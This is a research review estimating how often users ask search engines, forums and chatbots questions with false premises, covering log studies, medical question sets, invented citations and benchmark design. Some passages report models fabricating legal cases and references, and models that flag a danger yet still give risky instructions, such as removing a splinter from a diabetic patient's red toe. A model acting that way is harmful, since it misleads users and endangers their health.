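Yu and colleagues attribute the low figure to Google's aggressive filtering. If they are right, false premises are more common among the questions people type into Google than in this dataset. Measuring the difference would require an unfiltered sample.

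### Searches that find nothing

Search logs contain the queries that Natural Questions leaves out, including one-off mistakes. Studies of searches that return no results show that the cause is usually something other than a user asking about a thing that doesn't exist.

*Characterizing Web Search Queries that Match Very Few or No Results* (Altingovde, Blanco and colleagues, 2012) started from 660,000 different queries in a log of AOL searches. An earlier study had sent them to a Yahoo API, and about 16,000 returned nothing. About 11,000 of those still returned nothing when tried again some months later. When the researchers entered these into the ordinary search pages of Google, Bing and Yahoo, only 665 returned nothing on at least one of the three, even after the engine had tried to correct the query. That is about one in 1,000 of the original queries.

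Four judges read each of the 665 failed queries. 57% contained a web address, and nearly half of those addresses were malformed. At least 21% of the queries had no meaning, such as repeated keystrokes. Only 3%, or about 20 queries, clearly made sense and had no typing error. The judges were unsure about many others, so the real number is probably higher. Even these 20 are not necessarily about things that don't exist.

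The failure rate depends little on what users believe. Before any correction, one engine returned no results for 2% of the 11,000 hard queries, while the other two returned none for 15% and 17%. All three received the same queries, so users' false beliefs can't explain the difference, which came entirely from what each engine had indexed and how it matched words.

False premises may be common even when few searches fail, because search engines often replace a query with a guess at what the user meant. In two of the three engines, nearly half of the replaced queries would have returned no results as typed. Replacement helps users who misspelled a real name, but it also hides searches for names of things that don't exist.

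An invented name or nonsense phrase can also return search results simply because someone once searched for it. Several websites have reposted the published AOL search logs, so a search for a nonsense phrase from the logs can find a page that lists it. For the queries that one engine answered without suggesting a correction, Altingovde and colleagues traced 38% of first-page results to just five such sites.

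More recent data suggest the same. Robertson and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media as links to search results, and ran them through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Google showed a warning banner on about 1%. Nearly all of these banners said that there were few great matches or none. Query length predicted this kind of banner better than anything else the researchers measured, which suggests that the banner often reflects the difficulty of matching many words at once. The researchers caution that shared queries don't represent what users ordinarily search for.

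One of their examples is the query "vril lizards droning process", which concerns parasitic lizards from a conspiracy theory. The lizards don't exist, but Google returned a page of websites that support the theory. Researchers call this a *data void*, a topic on which search results are scarce, unstable, or mostly unreliable or irrelevant. A system that treated search results as proof of existence would accept false premises on these topics. Google's separate banner for unreliable results appeared on about 0.02% of the queries in the first round and on none in the last. Robertson and colleagues used a model trained to recognise such result pages, and estimated that they made up between 0.44% and 1.16% of the total.

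Failed searches in library catalogues and online shops don't reliably measure how often people look for things that don't exist. A person who searches a catalogue for a particular title, which librarians call a known-item search, believes that the book exists. But the search also fails if the library doesn't own the book or the reader has misspelled the author's name. To find the share of searches that were for nonexistent books, someone would have to correct the spelling in each failed search and then check it against a much fuller record than the library's own. The web addresses in the AOL log raise the same difficulty. About a third of the failed queries contained a properly formed address that the engine couldn't find, and the log doesn't show whether the site had closed, had never existed, or was missing from the index.

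A failed search is more useful as evidence about a single question. If a user asks about a correctly spelled medicine and a thorough index of medicines doesn't list it, the probability of a false premise rises sharply. A failed search of a small company's help pages would raise it only a little.

### What Google has said about false-premise searches

Google can see all its own queries, but its public statements don't give a frequency for false-premise questions. In August 2022, Google announced a change to featured snippets, the boxes at the top of a results page that highlight an answer from a website. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had produced a snippet that gave the correct date of Lincoln's assassination as the answer. Google described false premises of this kind as "not very common" and reported that it now showed 40% fewer snippets for them.

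The 40% figure measures how often Google stopped highlighting an answer, not how often people ask false-premise questions. Such questions could also be "not very common" and still be very numerous. Robertson and colleagues' estimates of daily data voids imply about 5 billion Google searches a day. If one search in 1,000 had a false premise, that would be 5 million a day.

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from search results. Soon afterwards, when asked "How many rocks should I eat?", the system repeated advice from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. In its response, *AI Overviews*, Google said that practically nobody had asked this question before screenshots of the answer spread. It also reported new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors,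 and said it had built better ways to detect nonsensical queries.

The only rate in the post is for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, and an overview that explains a fictitious event may not break any of them.

In April 2025 users discovered that they could type an invented saying followed by "meaning" into Google and receive a confident explanation. Android Authority (2025) gives the example "an empty cat is worth a dog's ransom". Google replied that for "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches" its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and that an AI Overview sometimes also appears to provide helpful context (Android Authority, 2025).

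People who invent a proverb to test a search engine don't believe it exists. Their queries still raise the frequency of false premises in the log, and a detector should still flag those queries, but a wrong answer misleads the testers much less than it would a sincere user. Google's account of the rock question suggests that such testing can come in bursts after a mistake becomes famous. A developer who samples queries during a burst would overestimate how many users are mistaken.

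Sincere false premises may gradually become more common. Google reported in the same 2024 post that people who see AI Overviews ask longer and more complex questions. Longer questions can contain more assumptions, so samples of older searches may understate how often people now ask false-premise questions.

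## How often forum and chatbot users ask false-premise questions

Search logs contain few of the long, puzzled questions that people ask each other or a chatbot. The main evidence on those comes from a labelled set of Reddit questions, 26% of which have a false premise, and a set of 100 questions put to ChatGPT, about 13% of which do. The difference suggests that forum users ask false-premise questions more often than chatbot users, though much of it may come from how the two teams chose and labelled their questions.

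### The Reddit questions in CREPE

Yu and colleagues built the CREPE dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They kept questions and replies with many upvotes, dropped those with offensive words, and labelled 8,466 questions posted in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 2,202 (26.0%) had a false premise. The rate was 26.2% in 2018, 27.2% in the first half of 2019 and 25.0% in the second half, and differences that small could be due to chance.

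Hired annotators usually lack the knowledge to judge whether a premise is false, so Yu and colleagues gave them the most upvoted reply to each question and asked whether it identified a false premise. Two annotators labelled each question separately, and either could discard it as subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience. A third annotator settled disagreements, though the paper's appendix describes a longer procedure in which two more experienced validators reviewed the disagreements and a third stepped in if they split.

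The 26% is therefore the share of popular factual questions where the top reply corrects an assumption the asker made. It excludes questions with a false premise that the top reply ignores, and includes questions with a true premise that the top reply wrongly corrects.

Selecting questions by upvotes could raise or lower the rate of false premises. A question built on a common misconception often gets a satisfying correction, which readers upvote. But readers may also skip questions that seem confused. Labelling a sample of the forum's unpopular questions would settle this, but nobody has done it. The forum also attracts people who know they don't understand something, and they are probably more likely than average to have a premise wrong.

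Even with these methods, some labels are debatable. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies at once, and the top reply was that boards meet only occasionally and don't run the company day to day. The user may have thought that boards do run the company, or may just have wondered about the workload.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the replies help by having people label 186 questions with the top reply and 186 without it. On a 100-point score that gives equal weight to false-premise and sound questions, people who saw the reply scored 85 against the official labels, compared with 71 for people who searched the web. The researchers examined 44 of the second group's mismatches with the official labels and attributed 43% to matters on which reasonable people disagree, 23% to conflicting information online, and 11% to errors in the official labels. Labels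 made without an expert's reply, like those in the ChatGPT count, probably have similar problems.

### What the false premises were about

Yu and colleagues also sorted 50 of the false-premise questions by type.

| What is false | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the question says a thing does | 30% | How can light bounce off objects when it has no mass? (Light is absorbed, according to the reply.) |
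| A property the question leaves unstated | 22% | How does a phone tell a step from a random movement? (Most random movements are too gentle to resemble a step.) |
| A link between facts | 22% | Why can't modern technology reproduce Roman concrete? (The obstacle is a lost recipe.) |
| A claim stated in its own clause | 14% | If water must reach 100 degrees to become steam, why don't saunas burn people? |
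| The existence of something | 6% | What uses up the 70 GB that is missing from a 1 TB disk? |
| A generalisation with exceptions | 4% | How do insects survive winter with such short lives? |
| Nothing (a labelling mistake) | 2% | Why can't we make plastic decompose faster? |

If 26% of the forum's popular questions have a false premise, and 6% of those are about something that doesn't exist, then nonexistence questions make up about 1.6% of popular questions (0.06 × 0.26). The 6% is based on only three questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, which puts nonexistence questions between 0.5% and 4% of popular questions.

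Even the published example is about a real disk with a real capacity, rather than an invented drug or court case. The user wanted to know where 70 GB had gone. According to the reply, no space is missing, and the discrepancy comes from two definitions of a terabyte. A detector that looks up names in a database would not flag this question.

At a frequency of 1.6%, the detector from the earlier sections would be worth following only if a missed false premise did at least about 16 times as much harm as a false challenge. A system that looks for questions about things that don't exist needs stronger evidence, such as a name's absence from a complete register.

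The 1.6% rate may not apply to chatbots. Forum users mostly ask how and why familiar things work, so they rarely mention things that don't exist. People who ask a chatbot for a particular paper, product feature or legal case name more things, so they have more chances to name one that doesn't exist. The ChatGPT sample of 100 questions is too small to test this, because at a rate of 1.6% it would contain only one or two such questions.

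### Why another count of the same forum found 10%

Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, studied how people structure long answers. To remove questions that had no proper answer, they had crowdworkers check 1,035 question-and-answer pairs from "Explain Like I'm Five". In about 10% of the pairs, the answer rejected an assumption in the question.

Both samples are large enough that chance can't explain the gap. The 95% interval is about 8% to 12% for the lower figure and 25% to 27% for CREPE's. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to Xu and colleagues leaving out partial rejections. Xu and colleagues' definition fits this explanation, because it covers only answers that focus on rejecting the assumption "without answering the question". In their example, a user asked why people can handle hotter foods as they get older, and the reply doubted the premise because children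 in cultures with spicy food eat it without trouble.

The insect question in the table received a partial rejection. The reply said that some insects don't have such short lives, then explained how they survive the winter. CREPE includes this question, but it would probably not meet the stricter definition.

Xu and colleagues also dropped answers with fewer than three sentences or more than 15, which removed 42% of the forum's answers. Some of these must have been blunt rejections like "They don't." But this filter can't account for much of the gap, because nearly half of the dropped answers would have had to reject a premise to bring the overall rate up from 10% to 26%.

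If the definition explains all of the gap, then about three in five of CREPE's false-premise questions received a reply that corrected something and also answered the question. A model can likewise answer such a question and add the correction in a sentence. The 10% figure is therefore more relevant to how often a chatbot should withhold a direct answer, and the 26% figure to how often an answer should include a correction.

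Xu and colleagues' figure is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Across all the human-written answers checked, annotators' agreement on whether an answer rejected the question's premise was low (kappa = 0.33).

In their other two sources, the result depends strongly on who writes the answers. They checked 100 answers from WebGPT, which took questions from the same forum but had trained annotators write new answers from web pages. None rejected a premise, though about ten should have if the forum's 10% depended only on the questions. The WebGPT team may have picked easier questions. It is also plausible that someone paid to write an answer from search results tends to find one, whereas a forum expert is free to tell the asker that the question is confused.

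### The count of ChatGPT questions

Of the estimates here, only Wang and colleagues' comes from chatbot conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to have recorded in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. They picked 500 random user messages that ended in a question mark. One researcher went through them, discarding some, until they had labelled 100 as either sound or having a false premise. About 13% of those 100 had a false premise (95% interval: 8% to 21%).

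Two more annotators then labelled 50 of the questions each, and their labels matched the original ones 85% of the time. Because most of the questions have no false premise, two people who each flagged 13 of the 100 questions at random would still agree on 77% of them. If both rounds of labelling flagged about 13 questions, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, close to the figure for Xu and colleagues.

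The annotators disagreed on 15 questions, more than the 13 finally counted as having false premises. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they settled the disagreements. If they counted about half of the disputed questions as having false premises, both annotators flagged only five or six questions, and at least one flagged 20 or 21. The same questions could therefore give a rate near 6% under a strict standard and near 20% under a lenient one. This uncertainty is in addition to the sampling error.

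The count also leaves out questions that the first annotator could not label, for example because they required expertise in the field. Ordinary users are most likely to be mistaken on these questions, so dropping them probably lowers the estimate. Suppose that the annotator discarded 20 such questions for every 100 labelled, and that 30% of those 20 had a false premise. Including them would raise the rate from 13% to 16%.

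Such questions may be common in ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Health and wellness was a major part of personal use in all four.

Requests phrased as questions, such as "Can you make this paragraph shorter?", rarely have a false premise, so they may also lower the estimate. The annotator discarded messages that weren't questions, but it is unclear whether that included these requests. If a third of the 100 were such requests, the rate among the real questions would be 13 in 67, or 19%.

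Requiring a question mark also excludes messages typed like search engine queries, such as the one about the Mars stock symbol, and instructions like "explain why the sun doesn't rotate". It is hard to guess whether such messages contain more or fewer false premises than the ones in the sample.

The count covers only English messages because the annotator discarded the rest, which could be a large share. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia were in a language other than English, with Persian the most common.

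WildChat may not resemble ChatGPT use in general. In the same study, Ma and colleagues classified 61% of the Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37% in OpenAI's own data on ChatGPT users worldwide. Greetings, role play and personal reflection made up less than 10% of the Australian conversations in most months of 2023 and 2024, but 60% in June 2025. WildChat samples from different periods could therefore contain quite different kinds of question.

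### From questions to all messages

A developer who checks the premises of every message needs to know how many messages are false-premise questions. Most messages to a chatbot aren't questions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* sorts ChatGPT messages into three groups: *asking*, where the user wants information or clarification; *doing*, where the user wants the chatbot to produce something or carry out a task; and *expressing*, where the user shares views or feelings without requesting information or action.

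Worldwide, asking accounted for 42.1% of messages in the OpenAI data that Ma and colleagues used for comparison. UNU, the United Nations University, reported a share of 49% in its summary of an earlier study. If 13% of asking messages have a false premise, the share of all messages is

0.421 × 0.13 = 0.055, or about 5.5%.

Using the higher figure for asking gives 6.4%. Accounting only for sampling error in the 13% figure gives a range of about 3% to 9%. UNU cites 2.5 billion daily messages for ChatGPT, and 5.5% of those would be more than 130 million false-premise questions a day.

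Multiplying the two figures assumes that messages ending in a question mark have false premises as often as asking messages do, although the two groups only partly overlap. The asking category is also broader than factual questions, because it includes requests for advice. OpenAI's narrower "seeking information" category covers specific facts, products and recipes. It made up 20% of the Australian conversations and slightly less of OpenAI's worldwide messages. Counting only this category would lower the estimated share of all messages that have false premises to about 2.6%.

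Only 13.9% of the Australian conversations counted as asking, which would imply that 1.8% of messages are false-premise questions. But 20% counted as seeking information, so at least 6% of the conversations must have sought information but had a label other than asking. Ma and colleagues assigned these labels with a language model, using instructions from earlier research, and didn't check the results by hand. OpenAI's worldwide figure is a safer basis for the conversion.

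These figures don't cover false premises in messages that aren't questions. A request for a short biography of the linguist who invented the lightbulb counts as "doing" because it asks for a piece of writing, but it has the same false premise as a question about which linguist invented the lightbulb. The share of all messages with a false premise is therefore higher than the share that are false-premise questions, but how much higher is unknown.

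The choice of denominator for the false-premise rate affects whether a detector is worth using. At 5.5%, the detector from the earlier sections is worth using only if a missed false premise is at least 4.3 times as bad as a false challenge, up from 1.7 times at 13%. This assumes that the detector flags harmless requests as often as it flags sound questions. A developer can avoid the higher threshold by first identifying which messages are questions and checking only those.

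The share also depends on the setting. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that "asking" is still the largest category outside work, but people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as they are elsewhere. A workplace assistant will probably receive fewer false-premise questions per message than a general chatbot, even if its users are mistaken just as often when they ask something.

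Recent log studies are far larger than the sample of 100 questions, but they sort messages by topic, purpose and intent, and don't check whether premises are true. Labelling 1,000 WildChat questions for false premises would be a small project by comparison. If 13% had one, the confidence interval would narrow to between 11% and 15%, although annotators would still disagree about what counts as a false premise.

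### Comparing the estimates

The table collects the estimates for general users, including the two from Google queries in the previous section. The intervals reflect sampling error only.

| Source | Share of what | What counts | Sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Filtered Google queries | The linked Wikipedia page can't confirm the premise | 100 unanswerable queries, scaled up | 11% | 8% to 14% |
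| Yu and colleagues | Filtered Google queries | The premise is false as a matter of general knowledge | Not given | Under 5% | Not given |
| Yu and colleagues | Popular Reddit questions | The top reply rejects a premise, fully or partly | 8,466 questions | 26% | 25% to 27% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit questions with answers of 3 to 15 sentences | The answer rejects a premise and doesn't answer the question | 1,035 pairs | 10% | 8% to 12% |
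| Yu and colleagues | Popular Reddit questions | The question assumes that something nonexistent exists | 50 false-premise questions, scaled down | 1.6% | 0.5% to 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | English ChatGPT messages that end in a question mark | An annotator judges a premise false | 100 questions | 13% | 8% to 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, scaled by OpenAI's share of asking | All ChatGPT messages | The message is a question with a false premise | As above | 5.5% | 3% to 9% |

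The difference between 26% for Reddit and under 5% for Google queries is the most likely to be real, because Yu and colleagues applied the same definition to both. Popular requests for an explanation seem to contain false premises at least five times as often as popular searches for a fact. Xu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with 2% of answers rejecting a premise among 263 Google queries with paragraph-length answers, compared with 10% on Reddit. That comparison is weaker because the Google answers were Wikipedia paragraphs written by people who had never seen the questions.

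The two Reddit figures differ mainly because of their definitions, and so do the two Google figures.

It is unclear whether chatbot users ask fewer false-premise questions than forum users. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the chatbot rate of 13% and the forum rate of 26%, but differences in annotation might. CREPE's annotators could see a knowledgeable reply to each question. Wang and colleagues' annotators relied on their own judgement and set aside questions they couldn't assess, so they may have missed subtle mistakes that a forum expert would have corrected. The chatbot rate also isn't lower than the stricter Reddit figure of 10%. A fair comparison would need the same annotators to label questions from both sources, with expert answers to both.

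## How the frequency varies with subject and user

A rate of 13% for ChatGPT questions in general is of very little use to the developer of a pharmacy chatbot or a legal assistant. Wang and colleagues expected more false premises in fields where most users are not experts. Most of the evidence that could test this comes from health questions, but several of these studies measured how models reply to false-premise questions, not how often people ask them.

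### Questions about medicines

Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, measured the frequency of false-premise questions using Google's "People also ask" box, which lists questions related to a search. They searched for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States. For each drug, a program clicked a random question in the box, which made Google add more, then clicked one of the new ones, continuing for up to ten steps. Two runs per drug produced 4,012 different questions in total.

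GPT-5 labelled 646 of them (16.1%) as having a false premise. One example is "Why is metformin banned in the US?", about a widely prescribed diabetes drug. It labelled another 302 (7.5%) as implying a dangerous intention, such as "Can humans take trazodone for dogs?" Those questions need a careful reply, but they don't count towards the 16.1%.

Google chooses which suggested questions to show, and the dataset counts each question once, whether ten people ask it or a million do. The share of false-premise questions in the dataset may therefore differ from the share among the questions people type. That second share would be 9% if people asked the average false-premise question half as often as the average sound question, and 28% if they asked it twice as often.

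The false-premise label is also broad. GPT-5 was told to treat any superlative as assuming a single best or worst option, so "What is the best medication for anxiety?" counts as a false-premise question, though most people who ask it would be happy with a short list of common treatments.

GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 75% of a validation set of about 60 questions. GPT-5-mini, given the same instructions, confirmed only 359 of the 646, or 8.9% of all the questions. Labelling errors distort the measured rate more when false premises are uncommon. If the true rate were 8%, a labeller that caught 80% of false premises and wrongly marked 10% of other questions would give a rate of about 16%. The medication figure is therefore weak evidence that false premises are more common in health questions than in ChatGPT questions in general, where the rate is 13%.

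### How earlier questions change the probability

Xiong and colleagues also found that 23.5% of questions immediately following a false-premise question had a false premise too, compared with 14.9% of those following a question without one. Going from a path with no false premises to one made up entirely of them multiplied the odds of another by between 1.4 and 3.4.

A system deciding whether to challenge a question should therefore start from the frequency of false premises given the conversation so far, not the average over all questions. When the detector from the earlier sections flags a question, the chance that it has a false premise is 55% if the previous question had one and 41% if it didn't. If challenging a sound question is as bad as answering one with a false premise, the threshold for challenging is 50%, so the system should challenge a flagged question only when the previous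 question had a false premise. This assumes that the detector works equally well in both situations.

These numbers may not apply to real conversations, because a program generated the path by clicking at random. Google shows questions similar to the last one clicked, and some drugs probably attract more myths than others. Either could produce the pattern without one false belief leading to another. In a conversation, the user's next question also depends on the reply. A user who gets an invented explanation for a metformin ban might well ask when the ban began, but would have no reason to ask after learning that metformin is not banned.

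### What doctors and models do with patients' false premises

Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered the 359 questions that both labellers marked as having a false premise. GPT-5 dealt with the premise properly in 91% of its replies, Google's medical model MedGemma in 89%, GPT-4o in 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84%. Five of the other six models, all open, scored below 50%, including three built for medicine that scored between 16% and 28%.

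GPT-5's score is probably too high. A question entered the test only if GPT-5 had already recognised its false premise, so the questions most likely to fool it were missing. GPT-5 also graded the replies. Because Xiong and colleagues tested no questions without false premises, the scores don't measure how often each model wrongly challenges a premise.

Patients who write to a doctor give more detail than people who type a search. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer. The study was designed to test models, but its counts also give a rough frequency of false-premise questions. It started with about 51,000 questions from 2013 to 2022, each paired with a clinician's reply, and kept 33,090 after removing posts that relied on images, had later edits or were too short.

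GPT-5 then summarised what each patient had asked and what the clinician had addressed. It flagged a pair only if the clinician addressed a different question, rejected the patient's premise, and did not reasonably answer the original question. Sambara and colleagues call this *redirection*. In one example, altered to protect privacy, a patient whose smart ring shows a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute asks whether to see a doctor about a chest examination. The physician replies that the reading can't be right, because at that rate the patient would be unresponsive.

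GPT-5 flagged 1,415 pairs, or 4.3%. Sambara and colleagues removed some that depended on missing context, which left 1,103 for the dataset. The true rate of redirection is probably higher than 4.3%, because a physician who checked 60 of the 31,675 unflagged pairs found one redirection that GPT-5 had missed. If the same proportion held across all the unflagged pairs, GPT-5 would have missed about 530 redirections and the true rate would be nearly 6%, but an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.

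Even 6% would leave out some false premises, because the definition excludes replies that both correct the patient and answer the question. The closest comparison is the 10% that Xu and colleagues found for "Explain Like I'm Five" using a similarly strict definition. The medical figure could be lower because someone who lists symptoms and asks what is wrong assumes less than someone who asks why a supposed fact is true, so it doesn't show that patients are better informed. Some redirected questions contain no false premise in the usual sense, such as requests for a prediction that no doctor could make.

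Sambara and colleagues tested five models on 100 of the questions. They recorded whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still gave the patient what the clinician had avoided giving. In a second test, they told the models which assumptions were false.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave what the patient asked for | Still gave it when told what was false |
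|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both. In one test question, a 67-year-old who takes insulin and has a red toe asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned against removing it if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it. Physicians judged that this patient needed to be seen in person immediately.

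The last column suggests that better detection alone won't fix this. A system can detect a false premise and still answer as if it were true, so a benchmark that only checks for a correction will score these models too favourably. Like Xiong and colleagues, Sambara and colleagues did not measure false challenges.

### Leading questions and the asker's circumstances

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) extracted about 11,000 health conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted *leading questions*, in which the user suggests a treatment and looks for agreement, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?" About 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading, and about 33% of conversations that asked about treatment contained a leading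 question.

This is not the frequency of false premises. A user who asks whether a drug will work hasn't assumed that it will, and can be answered "no", whereas a user who asks what dose of a herb to take for an illness has assumed that the herb is a suitable treatment.

Two clinicians read 75 leading questions to see how many proposed an inappropriate treatment. One identified 26 and the other 28, but only 18 questions (24% of the 75) were identified by both, so even clinicians evidently disagree about what counts as a mistaken assumption. If that sample is typical, about 5.5% of treatment messages ask about a treatment that both clinicians would reject, and about 11% ask about one that at least one would reject.

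Leading questions often came after the user had asked about treatment, which is some evidence from real users that the frequency changes during a conversation. Paruchuri and colleagues did not analyse the chatbots' replies systematically, because many came from old models. They do mention a user who wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home. The model replied that only professionals should do it but then gave instructions, much as GPT-5 did with the splinter.

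Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used a Gemini model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 health conversations, drawn from the same donated histories as *How People Use ChatGPT*. The share of conversations rated high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. These percentages don't measure how often users ask false-premise questions, because a reply to a sound question can be dangerous if it gives a dose without a warning, and a reply to a false-premise question can be safe.

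However, the study shows that the frequency estimates can miss risks that depend on what a user said in earlier chats. For 5,657 conversations, the user had revealed relevant health information in earlier chats, and the researchers had the model rate the replies again with that information. The model changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points.

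Someone who asks for a heavy lifting programme assumes that heavy lifting is safe for them. That is usually true, but it may be false for someone who recently had surgery. An annotator who sees only the question would mark its premise as true. Counts based on isolated questions therefore miss premises that are false only for the person asking, which may be common in health conversations.

The mix of questions also depends on the user. In India, questions about symptoms made up 15.2% of health conversations among users aged 18 to 25, and 19.1% among those aged 36 or over. A service for older people would get more questions about symptoms, but these figures don't show whether more of its questions would contain false premises.

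### Experts ask false-premise questions too

Experts also ask questions with false premises, because they ask about details they haven't checked. Yu and colleagues sampled 50 questions marked as unanswerable in QASPER, a set of questions that specialists in language processing asked about research papers in their field. Two of the 50 had answers after all, and 25% of the other 48 had a false premise.

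One specialist asked how many annotators had worked on a dataset that its creators had built automatically. Another asked why a paper's experiments used an older type of network instead of transformers, but the experiments also used BERT, which is a transformer. Both questions look sensible to anyone who hasn't read the paper closely.

Yu and colleagues compare this 25% with the similar figure for Reddit, but the Reddit figure is a share of all questions, while the QASPER figure is a share of unanswerable ones. If a tenth of the specialists' questions were unanswerable, for example, only 2.5% of all their questions would have false premises. The 25% also comes from just 48 questions, so with sampling error alone the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 39%.

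They call their figure a strict lower bound, since one annotator may lack the expertise to spot these mistakes, and they expect non-experts to make more of them. That is plausible, but they had no questions from non-experts about the same papers for comparison. Non-experts might also ask vaguer questions that assume less, since someone who has never heard of BERT, for example, is unlikely to ask why a paper didn't use it.

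In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned two lawyers for submitting judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented (Glynn, 2025, *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*). The lawyers could provide only excerpts from the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up and which cited more nonexistent cases. A request for the text of an invented case is a nonexistence question, and this incident shows that a model's own error can supply the false premise. A single incident can't show how often lawyers ask such questions.

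### Requests for books and articles that AI invented

Librarians now receive these questions regularly. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), a Michigan State University librarian said that before ChatGPT, a citation someone sent in almost certainly existed. Reference librarian Eddie Kristan said in 404 Media's *Librarians are being asked to find AI hallucinated books* that readers had been requesting invented books since late 2022.

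Kristan's requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of two American newspapers printed an AI-generated reading list that credited fake titles to real authors. Many readers then asked for the same nonexistent books. These readers wanted what they asked for, unlike the people who typed invented proverbs into Google.

The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and that some of these contain invented citations, as Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. This is the only percentage in these reports, and it covers all the questions ChatGPT wrote, whether or not they ask about things that don't exist. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, had expected requests for nonexistent articles to fall as people learned about the problem, but reports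 that they kept coming, without giving a count.

How often references are fabricated depends heavily on where they come from. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a check of 97.1 million references, of which about one in 24,000 (4,046) were fabricated. The same review cites earlier studies in which language models fabricated between 30% and 69% of the biomedical references they produced. Newer models may fabricate fewer, especially if they search the web.

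Suppose a user asks for an article, a search finds nothing, and this result is 100 times as likely for an invented article as for a real one. If the reference came from a published biomedical paper, the chance that the article doesn't exist is still only about 0.4%, so the search probably missed it. If the reference came from a chatbot that invents 30% of its references, the chance is 98%. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to disclose when a source came from AI. A chatbot could ask users to do the same, and it can check its own earlier replies for the reference.

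Even a modest number of these requests could noticeably raise the overall frequency. Suppose 5% of the questions a chatbot receives are about references from an AI model, and 30% of those references are invented. If 1.6% of the other questions are nonexistence questions, as the Reddit sample suggests, the overall share rises to about 3%.

Invented references also make a premise harder to check. In the CIDRAP figures, the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented citations, and warns that these spread into the databases that researchers and AI systems rely on. Some already appear in Google Scholar, according to Ojala, so a search for an invented article can return a result.

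Glynn points out that proving a reference doesn't exist is time-consuming at best and sometimes impossible. It is even harder for archives, because a unique document may not appear in any other catalogue. Glynn proposes that journals require authors to show editors the full text of everything they cite. A chatbot can apply a similar test by looking for the article itself, since a citation is no longer good evidence that an article exists.

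## What false-premise benchmarks measure

Benchmarks estimate how often a model answers a false-premise question as asked and how often it disputes a sound question. To decide when a system should abstain, a developer needs both error rates and the share of users' questions that have false premises. Benchmarks don't show that share, because the researchers who build a test set choose its mix of questions.

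### How the test sets are made

Many test sets pair each false-premise question with a sound one. Twenty annotators wrote the 2,365 such pairs in FalseQA, which *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) introduced. One of the questions asks how many eyes the sun has, though a real user is unlikely to believe it has any. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, point out that the annotators made up these assumptions on request and that the questions vary little.

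Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024), in *Syn-QA2*, produced 1,812 question pairs by swapping names. They started with a fact, for example that the actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan are related, and replaced one person with someone similar. The sound question asks how Imran Khan is related to Aamir Khan, and the false-premise question asks how Ranbir Kapoor is related to Aamir Khan. Because only one name differs, the phrasing can't explain why a model handles the two questions differently. The method needs careful checking, though. In the simpler of the two sets, the researchers discarded 788 of 1,953 candidate pairs because the new name had not made the premise false.

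Other sets contain only false premises. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) introduces EchoMist, which is built from false claims that are both widely shared and harmful. The set has 309 queries from real chatbot conversations, 222 from social media and 2,160 that GPT-4 wrote from the same claims. In 77% of the queries, the user takes the claim for granted, for example asking how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation. In the rest, the user asks whether the claim is true. Cancer-Myth similarly collects patients' questions based on false beliefs about cancer.

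| Test set | Source of the questions | Size | Share with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Annotators | 4,730 questions | 50% |
| Syn-QA2 | Names swapped by a program | 3,624 questions | 50% |
| (QA)² | Google queries | 570 test questions | 50% |
| CREPE | Reddit | 3,004 test questions | 25% |
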